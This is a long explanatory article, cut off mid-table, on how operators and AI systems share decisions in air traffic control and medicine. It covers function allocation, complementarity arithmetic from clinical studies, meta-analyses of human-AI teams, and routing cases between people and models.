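# How human operators and automated systems share work in safety-critical operations

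## How do operators and automated systems share work?

In safety-critical operations, where a mistake can injure or kill people, most work now involves both an automated system and a trained operator, the person responsible for the running process. Pilots fly with autopilots, radiologists read scans alongside diagnostic software, and nuclear plant operators depend on computer-triggered alarms. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined how to divide work between operator and machine since a 1951 report on air traffic control.

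An air traffic controller is watching two airliners on converging paths. One of them, BAW123, needs to climb, but AEU666 is in the way. British trainee controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). They also learn to do this in a fail-safe way, so that the aircraft would stay apart even if no further instruction reached them. A good solution here is to turn AEU666 so that it passes behind BAW123, which can then climb. A computer that has spotted the conflict could propose the heading for that turn as an advisory, which the controller can accept, change or reject.

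Advisories of this kind are still mostly confined to simulators. Carvell and several co-authors work at NATS, the main British air traffic control company. As of January 2026, they described the tools in service as predicting flight paths and flagging possible conflicts without suggesting what to do about them. The closest system to automated decision-making, in their account, was ARGOS, a prototype that the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol was developing and had not yet put into operation. In simulated traffic, a rule-based program named Hawk handles the whole exchange, giving two aircraft complementary headings so that they can safely swap altitudes.

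As a computer takes on more of this work, the controller's job gradually moves towards supervisory control, in which a computer acts on the process for the operator. She plans what the computer should do, instructs it, monitors it, diagnoses problems, steps in if necessary, and learns from the experience. A controller who reads each advisory and then radios the pilot herself is still controlling traffic with the computer's advice, but she becomes a full supervisor when the computer transmits the turns and she watches for bad ones.

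### The Fitts list

Somebody has to decide which of these tasks go to the controller and which to the computer. That decision is function allocation, and the 1951 report, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited, offered a general answer to it in the form of 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, set out all of them. People, on this list, were better at

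- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule
- exercising judgement.

On the list, machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repetitive routine, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deductive reasoning (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list means that each task goes to whichever side does it better. The computer would calculate how close AEU666 and BAW123 will come, and the controller would decide what to do about the thunderstorm that rules out the obvious turn.

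Several entries in the list are now out of date. Machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, and computers now beat people at some kinds of pattern recognition. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. In 1962, Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Dekker and Woods (2002) raised a more serious objection, which would hold even if every entry were up to date. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at") argued that lists of this type assume a machine can take over one piece of the work and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the more pressing question is how to make people and machines work well together.

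Without the tool, the controller finds conflicts by scanning the traffic, which also keeps her informed about every other aircraft in her sector. If a computer does the search, she may lose that awareness. She also takes on new work, because she has to judge, perhaps in seconds, a solution that she did not work out, and notice when the tool has missed a conflict. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may expand the problems with the human operator that designers meant to eliminate.

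*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) describes further problems with the list. People tend to be left with whatever the machine cannot do, plus monitoring the machine, which requires long vigilance and which people do poorly. The list also treats abilities as fixed, when they depend on the circumstances, and omits tasks that a person and a machine could do together or pass back and forth. According to the paper, designers still need to consider what each side is good at.

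De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory, not as a recipe for engineers. It predicts fairly well which tasks designers have automated, which are the routine and repetitive ones. They add that the critics' alternatives are hard to falsify and don't explicitly say whether to automate a particular function. They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated much of the later criticism. It urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down, and it recommended giving operators active roles, partly because activity keeps people alert and maintains their skills.

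This defence seems right, but it largely fails to answer Dekker and Woods's objection. A designer may know that a computer projects flight paths better than a controller does without knowing how well the controller will judge the computer's advisories. Designers can learn that only by studying the controller and the computer together.

### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a finer division of the work in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and much of the later research uses it. They agreed that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, but thought that designers still needed an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Their model splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage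 to a different extent. The table applies the stages to the two converging aircraft, comparing a version of the controller's tool that does little with one that does nearly everything.

| Stage | Low degree of automation | High degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar shows positions and altitudes; the controller looks up each flight's route and requests | The computer combines radar, routes and weather in one display and highlights the two aircraft |
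| Analysing it | The controller judges by eye whether the paths will come too close | The computer projects both paths and warns of the conflict |
| Choosing an action | The controller thinks of turning AEU666 behind BAW123 | The computer selects the turn |
| Carrying it out | The controller radios the instruction to the pilot | The computer sends the instruction unless the controller stops it |

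The degree of automation covers both how many of these stages the machine handles and how much authority it has in each. Many designs lie between the two columns. At the third stage, for instance, a computer might list every workable turn, rank the best three, or show only one. Older schemes put both on a single scale. In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed one with ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. A single scale cannot easily describe a tool that does nearly all of the analysis and none of the choosing. Carvell and colleagues report that controllers have roughly this kind of tool today.

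In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an American expert panel recommended a high level of automation for gathering, combining and presenting information. It also recommended automated aids for controllers' decisions, especially, in the near future, for resolving conflicts. For carrying out an action, it recognised only two options, a person or a machine. If the account from NATS is right, the advice on information has been followed much more than the advice on decisions. Nearly three decades later, controllers still work with decision advisories only in laboratory studies.

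### What counts as an improvement

Whether the tool helps depends on what the person and machine together are compared with. Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than without it. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is a stricter standard because the person and machine together must do better than either does alone.

Medicine has the clearest figures, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses studies in which doctors recorded their own diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. Radiologists classifying knee scans were right 76% of the time on their own and 77% after seeing the answers of a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time. This counts as augmentation because the radiologists improved, although the AI alone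 was more accurate than the pair. Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays were right 79% of the time on their own and 88% after seeing the answers of a real AI system, which was right 78% of the time. This counts as complementarity because the pair was more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. The spinal study used only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

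Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that combining a person and a machine can be worthwhile even without complementarity. Where full automation is unacceptable for legal, ethical or safety reasons, the combination only has to outperform the person alone. Much safety-critical work is currently like this. In air traffic control, performance is also hard to judge, because many different turns would keep AEU666 and BAW123 apart, and some are better controlling than others. Carvell and colleagues argue that good practice is hard to reduce to numbers, and they have expert instructors grade their programs' performance.

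### What the operator knows and believes

Three terms from psychology help explain why some pairs of operator and machine do well and others badly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over one's own correct judgement or correct evidence. The controller would have shown it if she had noticed that the proposed turn sent AEU666 towards a third aircraft and accepted the turn anyway. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse", and counted biased decisions and failures of monitoring among its results.

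In the knee study, there were 223 decisions in which the radiologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and the radiologist switched to the wrong answer in 21 of them. A switch does not prove bias, because a radiologist who was close to guessing has some reason to defer to the AI. The opposite mistake, keeping a wrong first answer when the AI was right, was much more common.

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the controller, this means knowing where the two aircraft are, seeing that BAW123 cannot climb yet, and expecting the paths to cross. The 1951 report described the same idea without using the term, observing that a person cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before.

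A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system generally behaves, which she uses to explain and predict what it does. It differs from situation awareness, which concerns the current traffic. If the controller knows that the computer ignores storms, she will check its advisories more carefully in bad weather. Campagner and colleagues describe a similar idea, "theory of machine", as a practical grasp of an AI system's strengths, limits and typical failures. It can be useful without being technically accurate.

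### Three open questions

As the knee study suggests, giving a competent controller a competent tool does not guarantee that the pair will outperform either one alone, because much depends on what happens when the two disagree.

The controller needs a workable idea of what the tool will do, and people who work together need compatible ideas of the task, the equipment and one another. Better shared understanding plausibly makes accidents less likely, but it is harder to establish how much it matters and what kind matters.

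Experienced controllers have characteristic ways of choosing what to do, when to do it and how much margin to leave. One may prefer to turn the aircraft that passes behind, while another changes altitudes early. A good enough model of a controller's strategy might improve the advice she gets. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a project based on the hypothesis that controllers would more readily accept advice that matched their own way of solving conflicts. The model might instead become the design for a system that replaces the controller. Fitts remarked in 1962 that if we understood how a person performs a function, we should be able to build a machine to perform it in the same way or better.

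## When does a person with an AI system do better than either alone?

Unlike the choice of a turn, the question of whether BAW123 and AEU666 will come too close if nobody intervenes has a right answer. Suppose the controller forms a view, sees the computer's prediction, and then decides. If she always keeps her own view, she is exactly as accurate as she was without the computer, and if she always adopts the computer's prediction, she is exactly as accurate as the computer. To be more accurate than either, she has to keep her view in some cases and adopt the computer's prediction in others, and choose correctly between them often enough.

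### Counting who was right

Campagner and colleagues calculated how often this must happen for the person and the machine together to do better than either alone. They code each case with three digits, for the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the controller correctly expects a conflict, the computer misses it and she sticks to her view, the case is 101. If she drops her view because the computer shows no conflict, it is 100.

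There are eight possible patterns. The table gives the counts for two of the paper's seven medical data sets. One is the knee-scan study described earlier. In the other, doctors rated the activity of ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, from endoscopies.

| Pattern | Person's first answer | Machine's answer | Final decision | Knee scans | Colitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 182 |
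| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 52 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 345 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 174 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 141 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 494 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 15 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 2,933 |

The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Both lists contain 011 and 111, which cancel, so the pair is more accurate than the machine when

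001 + 101 > 010 + 110.

The person's first answer is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111. Here 101 and 111 cancel, so the pair is more accurate than the person when

001 + 011 > 100 + 110.

On the knee scans, the radiologists and machine together were right 203 times when the machine alone was wrong, and wrong 249 times when it was right, so the pair made 46 fewer correct decisions than the machine. Compared with the radiologists alone, the pair corrected 47 errors and introduced 32, a net gain of 15. Over 1,548 decisions, the pair was about one percentage point more accurate than the radiologists and three points less accurate than the machine. Most of the shortfall against the machine came from cases where the radiologists kept their own answer when the machine disagreed. They were right to do so 202 times and wrong 238 times.

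The colitis study had the opposite result. The sums are 546 against 360 and 226 against 156. The pair scored 84%, compared with 83% for the doctors alone and 80% for the machine alone. In either study, someone who always sided with whichever partner was right would have scored about 95%, well above either pair's score.

### Human correction and algorithmic correction

Patterns 001 and 110 are usually rare, because people seldom abandon an answer that the machine has just confirmed. Campagner and colleagues call a way of deciding "agreement" if people using it never do this. Both patterns then have a count of zero, and the two inequalities become 101 > 010 and 011 > 100.

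The first condition, human correction, means that when the person and the machine disagree and the final decision follows the person, the machine is wrong more often than right. The second, algorithmic correction, means that when they disagree and the final decision follows the machine, the person is wrong more often than right. The paper's main theorem is that, under agreement, a pair achieves complementarity if and only if both conditions hold.

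If the machine is the more accurate partner, human correction alone is enough for the pair to do better than either partner. Because the machine is more accurate, 010 + 011 is larger than 100 + 101, so if 101 exceeds 010, then 011 must exceed 100. By the same reasoning, if the person is more accurate, only algorithmic correction needs to be checked.

Doctors working with an AI can do better than either alone even if they sometimes abandon correct answers that the AI shares, as long as they gain more from handling disagreements well. In the spinal X-ray study, orthopaedists changed their answer 16 times when they and the AI were both right and 10 times when both were wrong, a net loss of six correct decisions. When they and the AI disagreed, they rightly overruled it 45 times and wrongly 9 times, and they followed it to a right answer 38 times and to a wrong one 5 times. These gains more than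 made up for the six lost decisions, so the orthopaedists with the AI did far better than either alone.

In the colitis study, the pair got 70 more cases right than the doctors alone, but algorithmic correction accounts for only 33 of them (174 minus 141). The other 37 come from cases in which the doctor and the machine were both wrong, or both right, and the doctor then changed her answer. Some of these gains may come from a second look, which could have helped without any machine. If the rating had more than two levels, the doctor and the machine could also have made different mistakes. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that with more than two options, a pair can settle on an answer that neither partner proposed. The three-digit code does not distinguish between these possibilities.

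The theorem is a matter of arithmetic and holds for any set of counts. It shows designers which numbers to look at but doesn't explain why doctors produce them. Campagner and colleagues explain them using metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence tracks whether she is right. A radiologist who knows which of her readings are unreliable can give those up and keep the rest.

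The framework also distinguishes complementarity from appropriate reliance, the usual goal in this field, which means following the machine when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong. The colitis doctors did poorly on the first part of appropriate reliance. When they were wrong and the machine was right, they kept their wrong answer about two times in three. Even so, the doctors and the machine together did better than either alone.

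### The dominance trap

In three of the seven studies, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The last column of the table compares how often the doctors were right to reject the AI's advice with how often they were wrong to.

| Study | AI system | Doctors alone | AI alone | Pair | Rightly / wrongly held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
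| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

In all three successes, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, although only by a point in the spinal study. In all four failures, the AI was more accurate and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can prevent complementarity if experts do not spot the cases it gets wrong. They suggest that people may rely too much on a strong AI and stop looking for its mistakes.

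The counts fit the first half of this account better than the second. In all four failures, doctors kept wrong answers far more often than they gave up right ones, by 238 to 21 for the knee scans, 102 to 12 for the ECGs, 649 to 75 for bleeding and 350 to 61 for small-bowel lesions. If the radiologists in the knee-scan study had never given up a right answer because of the machine's advice, the pair would still have done worse than the machine alone, by 224 to 249. The same is true of the ECG and bleeding studies, but in the small-bowel study resisting bad advice would have been enough.

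To beat the machine, the radiologists needed to accept more of its good advice. They were wrong and the machine was right in 284 cases, and they switched to its answer in 46 of them. They would have had to switch in at least 93, without giving up any more of their own right answers.

Arithmetic also explains part of the problem. A more accurate machine makes fewer mistakes for a person to catch, and there are more cases in which the person would be wrong to overrule it. To find out whether more accurate machines also make people less vigilant, researchers would need to give weaker and stronger systems to comparable doctors, and these seven studies were not designed for that comparison.

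Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, which is another reason for caution, because a simulated system's errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real one's. Both studies with a real system reached complementarity, compared with one of the five with a simulated system. When either the doctor or the system was right, but not both, doctors went with the real systems about half the time but kept their own answer against the simulated ones in at least two-thirds of cases. Two studies are too few to attribute the better results to the use of real systems, particularly since the doctors outperformed the system in both.

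People do over-rely on machines in other settings. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model got right but produced no significant gain on the others. Participants who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The doctors in the seven medical studies had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, which plausibly made them more attached to their own.

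### The average across experiments

Seven data sets are too few to establish how common complementarity is. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which makes studies with different measures comparable. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

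On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, which is called augmentation. They typically did not achieve complementarity, which means beating both partners, and did worse than the better partner by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Results varied widely between experiments, and the strongest predictor was whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both partners by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

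Two tasks from one paper in the meta-analysis illustrate the split. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to detect fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. The second group improved a great deal, but would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave.

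Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, and Thomas Malone says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this is probably true when a human alone does better than the machine. This is a hypothesis, and the medical counts point to a simpler explanation that may also apply: people tend to keep their own answers. When the person is the better partner, this habit does little harm, because the pair starts from the higher of the two scores and every well-chosen switch to the machine's answer adds to it. When the machine is better, the pair starts from the lower score, and the person has to switch often and accurately just to catch up.

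In *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts making professional decisions and reached a related conclusion. They found that pairs did better than either partner alone when the person and the AI performed at similar, high levels. The spinal X-ray study fits this finding well. Evenly matched partners have the most to gain if they make different mistakes, because always following one would be little better than always following the other.

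The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis end in June 2023 and mostly tested AI that classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

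The second figure is much less reliable than the first. It is based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers did not measure how the AI performed by itself. Removing the outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research on different technologies show the same pattern.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 randomised trial in which access to a large language model made almost no difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Among the 50 physicians, those who could consult the model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

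*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports one exception, from an experiment in which people decided how much stock to order. A conventional optimisation program recommended an order, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the language model when each worked from the program's recommendation without the other. Some arrangements can therefore work even if pairs do worse on average, but identifying them in advance is harder. If AI systems continue to improve relative to people, there will be more tasks of the kind on which pairs have tended to do worse than the better partner alone.

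### Feedback and explanations

Explanations of the system's reasoning, which are meant to help the operator see when it is wrong, made almost no difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. On average, the person and system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this result reflects how researchers ran the experiments. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after deciding. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn what the machine was good at. Under these conditions, an explanation gives people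 a reason to believe the machine, but they cannot check whether such reasons are reliable.

Their re-analysis partly supports this. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI system together did worse on average than the better partner alone (g = -0.31, 95% interval -0.48 to -0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better on average (g = 0.30), but the interval runs from -0.18 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero or slightly negative. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

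This evidence is correlational because none of the experiments varied feedback. Berger and colleagues compared papers in which participants received feedback with papers in which they did not, and the two groups also differed in their tasks, participants and machines. The finding on combining explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from four papers, whose tasks included predicting reoffending, judging beer reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Feedback may have helped, or researchers may have tended to provide it in tasks where people would have done well anyway. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the effects stayed in the same direction. They agree that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can establish whether it helps.

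One earlier pair of experiments did vary it. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Participants predicted alone, then revised their answers after seeing the output of a model that was about 79% accurate. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive feedback or not, and to see one of two kinds of explanation or none.

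Feedback made people rely more on the model in both experiments, but significantly improved their accuracy in only one. Explanations did not improve accuracy, and the researchers did not detect any extra benefit from adding them to feedback, although that combination looked most promising in Berger and colleagues' re-analysis. Feedback also made people more erratic. The share of predictions that went further than the model's own rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the model's advice nearly doubled. People who had trusted the model and seen it fail tended to go against it afterwards.

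This is evidence against the stronger reading of Berger and colleagues' results, though perhaps only weak evidence. Each participant had only ten scored cases to learn from, and whether two strangers want to meet again is a noisy outcome that offers few clues to when the model will fail. Berger and colleagues also examined three data sets with results for each trial, and found that people learned over time to align with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

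Extra information can also change how often people follow a machine's advice without improving their judgment of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw explanations, some saw the advice broken down by type of input, and some saw both. Participants followed good advice or overrode bad advice in 62% of trials with the plain advice and 67% with both additions. They improved because they followed the machine more often, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. When they overrode the machine, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, and they would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. The newer meta-analysis also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, as would be expected if explanations mostly encourage people to follow a machine that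 is usually right.

Campagner and colleagues recommend using explanations differently, to show how reliable the machine is on the case at hand, for instance by highlighting areas of high uncertainty. They also recommend training users on examples of the machine's errors. Both ideas aim directly to help people correct the machine, but they did not test either one on their seven data sets.

### How far the experiments resemble operations

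According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings in which participants did one task at a time, and 332 came from studies with a single session. An air traffic controller handles many aircraft at once and may use the same tool for years. It is hard to say whether these differences would help or hurt her performance with the tool. Long experience could teach her where it fails, but a busy sector would leave her less time to check it.

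She may also get worse feedback than a laboratory participant. If she rejects an advisory and turns AEU666 her own way, she sees how her turn worked out but not what would have happened had she followed the advisory. If she accepts it and the aircraft stay apart, she doesn't learn whether her own plan would have been better. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is accurate and prompt and when people have useful cues to connect it with. Operators probably need someone to arrange such feedback, through simulator sessions or reviews of past cases.

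Many of the experiments recruited online workers, and Buschmeyer and colleagues doubt that findings from laypeople carry over to high-stakes work, since experts should be better at recognising bad advice. The 2024 meta-analysis gives little support to that doubt, because the average loss was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. All seven medical studies used qualified professionals, and four still failed.

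In nearly all of these experiments, the machine also advises on every case and the person makes the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the work in advance. Deferral, which sends each case either to the machine or to a person, avoids some of the problem of judging advice but has its own difficulties.

Finally, the three-digit code gives every mistake the same weight. A controller who wrongly expects a conflict turns an aircraft unnecessarily, but if she misses one, two aircraft may collide. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person in the process can be worthwhile, even where the AI is more accurate on average, if she reduces the number of rare and very serious errors. The radiologists who lowered the machine's score from 80% to 77% also caught 202 of its mistakes. Whether that was worthwhile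 depends on how serious those mistakes were compared with the 238 that the radiologists made, which the counts don't show.

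## Is it better to divide the cases or to decide them together?

When a person and a computer both judge every case, the person has to decide whether to rely on the computer's judgment. Deferral avoids this by giving each case to only one of them. The computer would judge the pairs of aircraft it can judge reliably and leave the others, perhaps including BAW123 and AEU666, to the controller, who would judge them without the computer's prediction.

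### How deferral works

A basic deferral system works in three steps.

1. For each case, the system estimates how likely the machine is to be right and how likely the person is. The machine's figure usually comes from its own confidence, which designers can measure by asking it for a probability or by checking how often it repeats the same answer. The person's figure can come from her record on similar cases.
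2. Designers use past cases with known answers to set a threshold. If the controller is right about 90% of the time on a certain kind of pair, the computer should keep such a pair only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.
3. The system keeps each new case with the machine if its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise sends the case to the person.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give the accuracy of such a system as

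accuracy of the machine + errors the person corrects − errors the person introduces,

where the last two terms are shares of all cases and include only cases that the system sends to the person. A perfect router would always pick a partner who is right, if there is one. It would beat the machine by the share of cases in which only the person is right, and beat the person by the share in which only the machine is right. The smaller of these shares is the most that deferral can add to the better partner.

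Deferral therefore works only if the person and the system make different mistakes and there is some way to tell in advance which one is likely to be wrong. The person's accuracy must also stay close to what it was when designers set the threshold. A threshold based on rested controllers in light traffic would send too many cases to a tired controller in heavy traffic. Shi and colleagues point out that standard methods treat the person's ability as fixed, although practice and computer assistance both change it.

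### Why calibration is not enough

A machine is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration alone is not enough for a router, because even a perfectly calibrated machine's confidence may not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Suppose two perfectly calibrated conflict-detection programs are each right on 80 out of 100 pairs of aircraft, and the controller is right on 75% of pairs of every kind. The first program reports 80% confidence every time, so no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The best policy is to let it decide every pair, for a score of 80. The second program reports 90% confidence on 60 pairs, of which it gets 54 right, and 65% confidence on the other 40, of which it gets 26 right. If it decides the 60 and sends the 40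 to the controller, she gets 30 of them right and the total rises to 84. This gain depends on her accuracy on the 40 lower-confidence pairs. If she were right on only 60% of them, the total would be 78, lower than the program's score alone.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues found values of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet model and 0.68 for Google's Gemini when the models stated their own confidence. Agreement among human raters predicted whether the humans were right less well, with a value of 0.64.

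Adjusting confidence scores to fit past results improves calibration, but it mostly stretches or compresses the scores without changing their order, so it does little to separate wrong answers from right ones. A good average can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if a model is too confident about one type of task and not confident enough about another. In the same study, adjustment brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy across all tasks combined, but the typical gap within individual datasets was still 14 to 18 percentage points.

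### A test of both arrangements

Shi and colleagues tested both ways of sharing decisions on the same 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting dangerous plans by AI agents, detecting deception by language models and answering factual questions. The 416 raters were crowd workers recruited online to judge AI outputs, not trained operators responsible for a running process. Three raters usually judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

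Without assistance, the people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a perfect router, which always picks a correct answer if either gives one, would have scored 78.0%. People were also more useful partners for an AI model than another AI model was. On the test items, a perfect router would have scored 78% to 79% when choosing between people and either Sonnet or Gemini, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models.

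The real routers captured almost none of this. Some sent an item to the people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, some followed whichever side was more confident, and others used a statistical prediction of who would be right. The researchers tried them in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they picked the router that had done best on the test items, which overstates how well routing works. Even these routers scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better. They also would not have saved any labour, because they chose between answers that both sides had already given.

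Deciding together failed in a different way, by making raters less accurate when the model was wrong. In one method, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. On the items Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On the items it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so it didn't show how many useful corrections raters no longer made. A second method, in which Gemini split the task into parts and pre-filled many of them, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items the model got wrong.

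Hiding the model's ranking did not stop raters from choosing wrong answers. In a deception dataset, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate on the screen was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. The wrong answers were apparently persuasive even without the ranking.

These results also suggest that designers cannot simply assist people and then route the cases, because assistance removed much of the disagreement from which a router could gain. When people saw Sonnet's candidates, they were right and the model wrong on only about 7% of all items, so by the same arithmetic even a perfect router would reach only about 72%.

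The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters is observational, because the researchers collected the conditions in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people to them at random. They also chose tasks on which a model scored below 70% in screening, so the figures are a poor guide to AI accuracy in general. If anything, this choice should have made it easier for people to contribute. Trained operators might know better than crowd workers when their judgement is reliable, which would give a router a stronger signal, but the study cannot show whether they do.

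### Combining and hiding predictions in hospitals

Adding trained staff's judgment to a model's does not always improve accuracy. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 574 triage nurses at six New York hospitals record whether they expected each emergency patient to need admission. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 86.7%. When the researchers added the nurse's answer to the model's as a vote, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly lower than the model's alone.

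The study is weaker evidence against the nurses than it looks. Its figures imply that about one patient in five was admitted, so answering "no" every time would have been about 80% accurate, which makes accuracy a crude measure here. The nurses also answered only yes or no, so the researchers could not give a confident nurse more weight than a doubtful one. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work in which nurses beat a scoring tool when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. A vote that weights every nurse's answer equally discards this information about confidence, which deferral requires.

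Another option is to let the clinician decide every case but see the machine's prediction only when it is likely to be reliable. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and at discharge which would return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hid them.

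The table gives AUROC scores, which here measure how well each method separates patients who had the bad outcome from those who did not. The last column gives the range of scores across three versions of the auditor.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77–0.78 |
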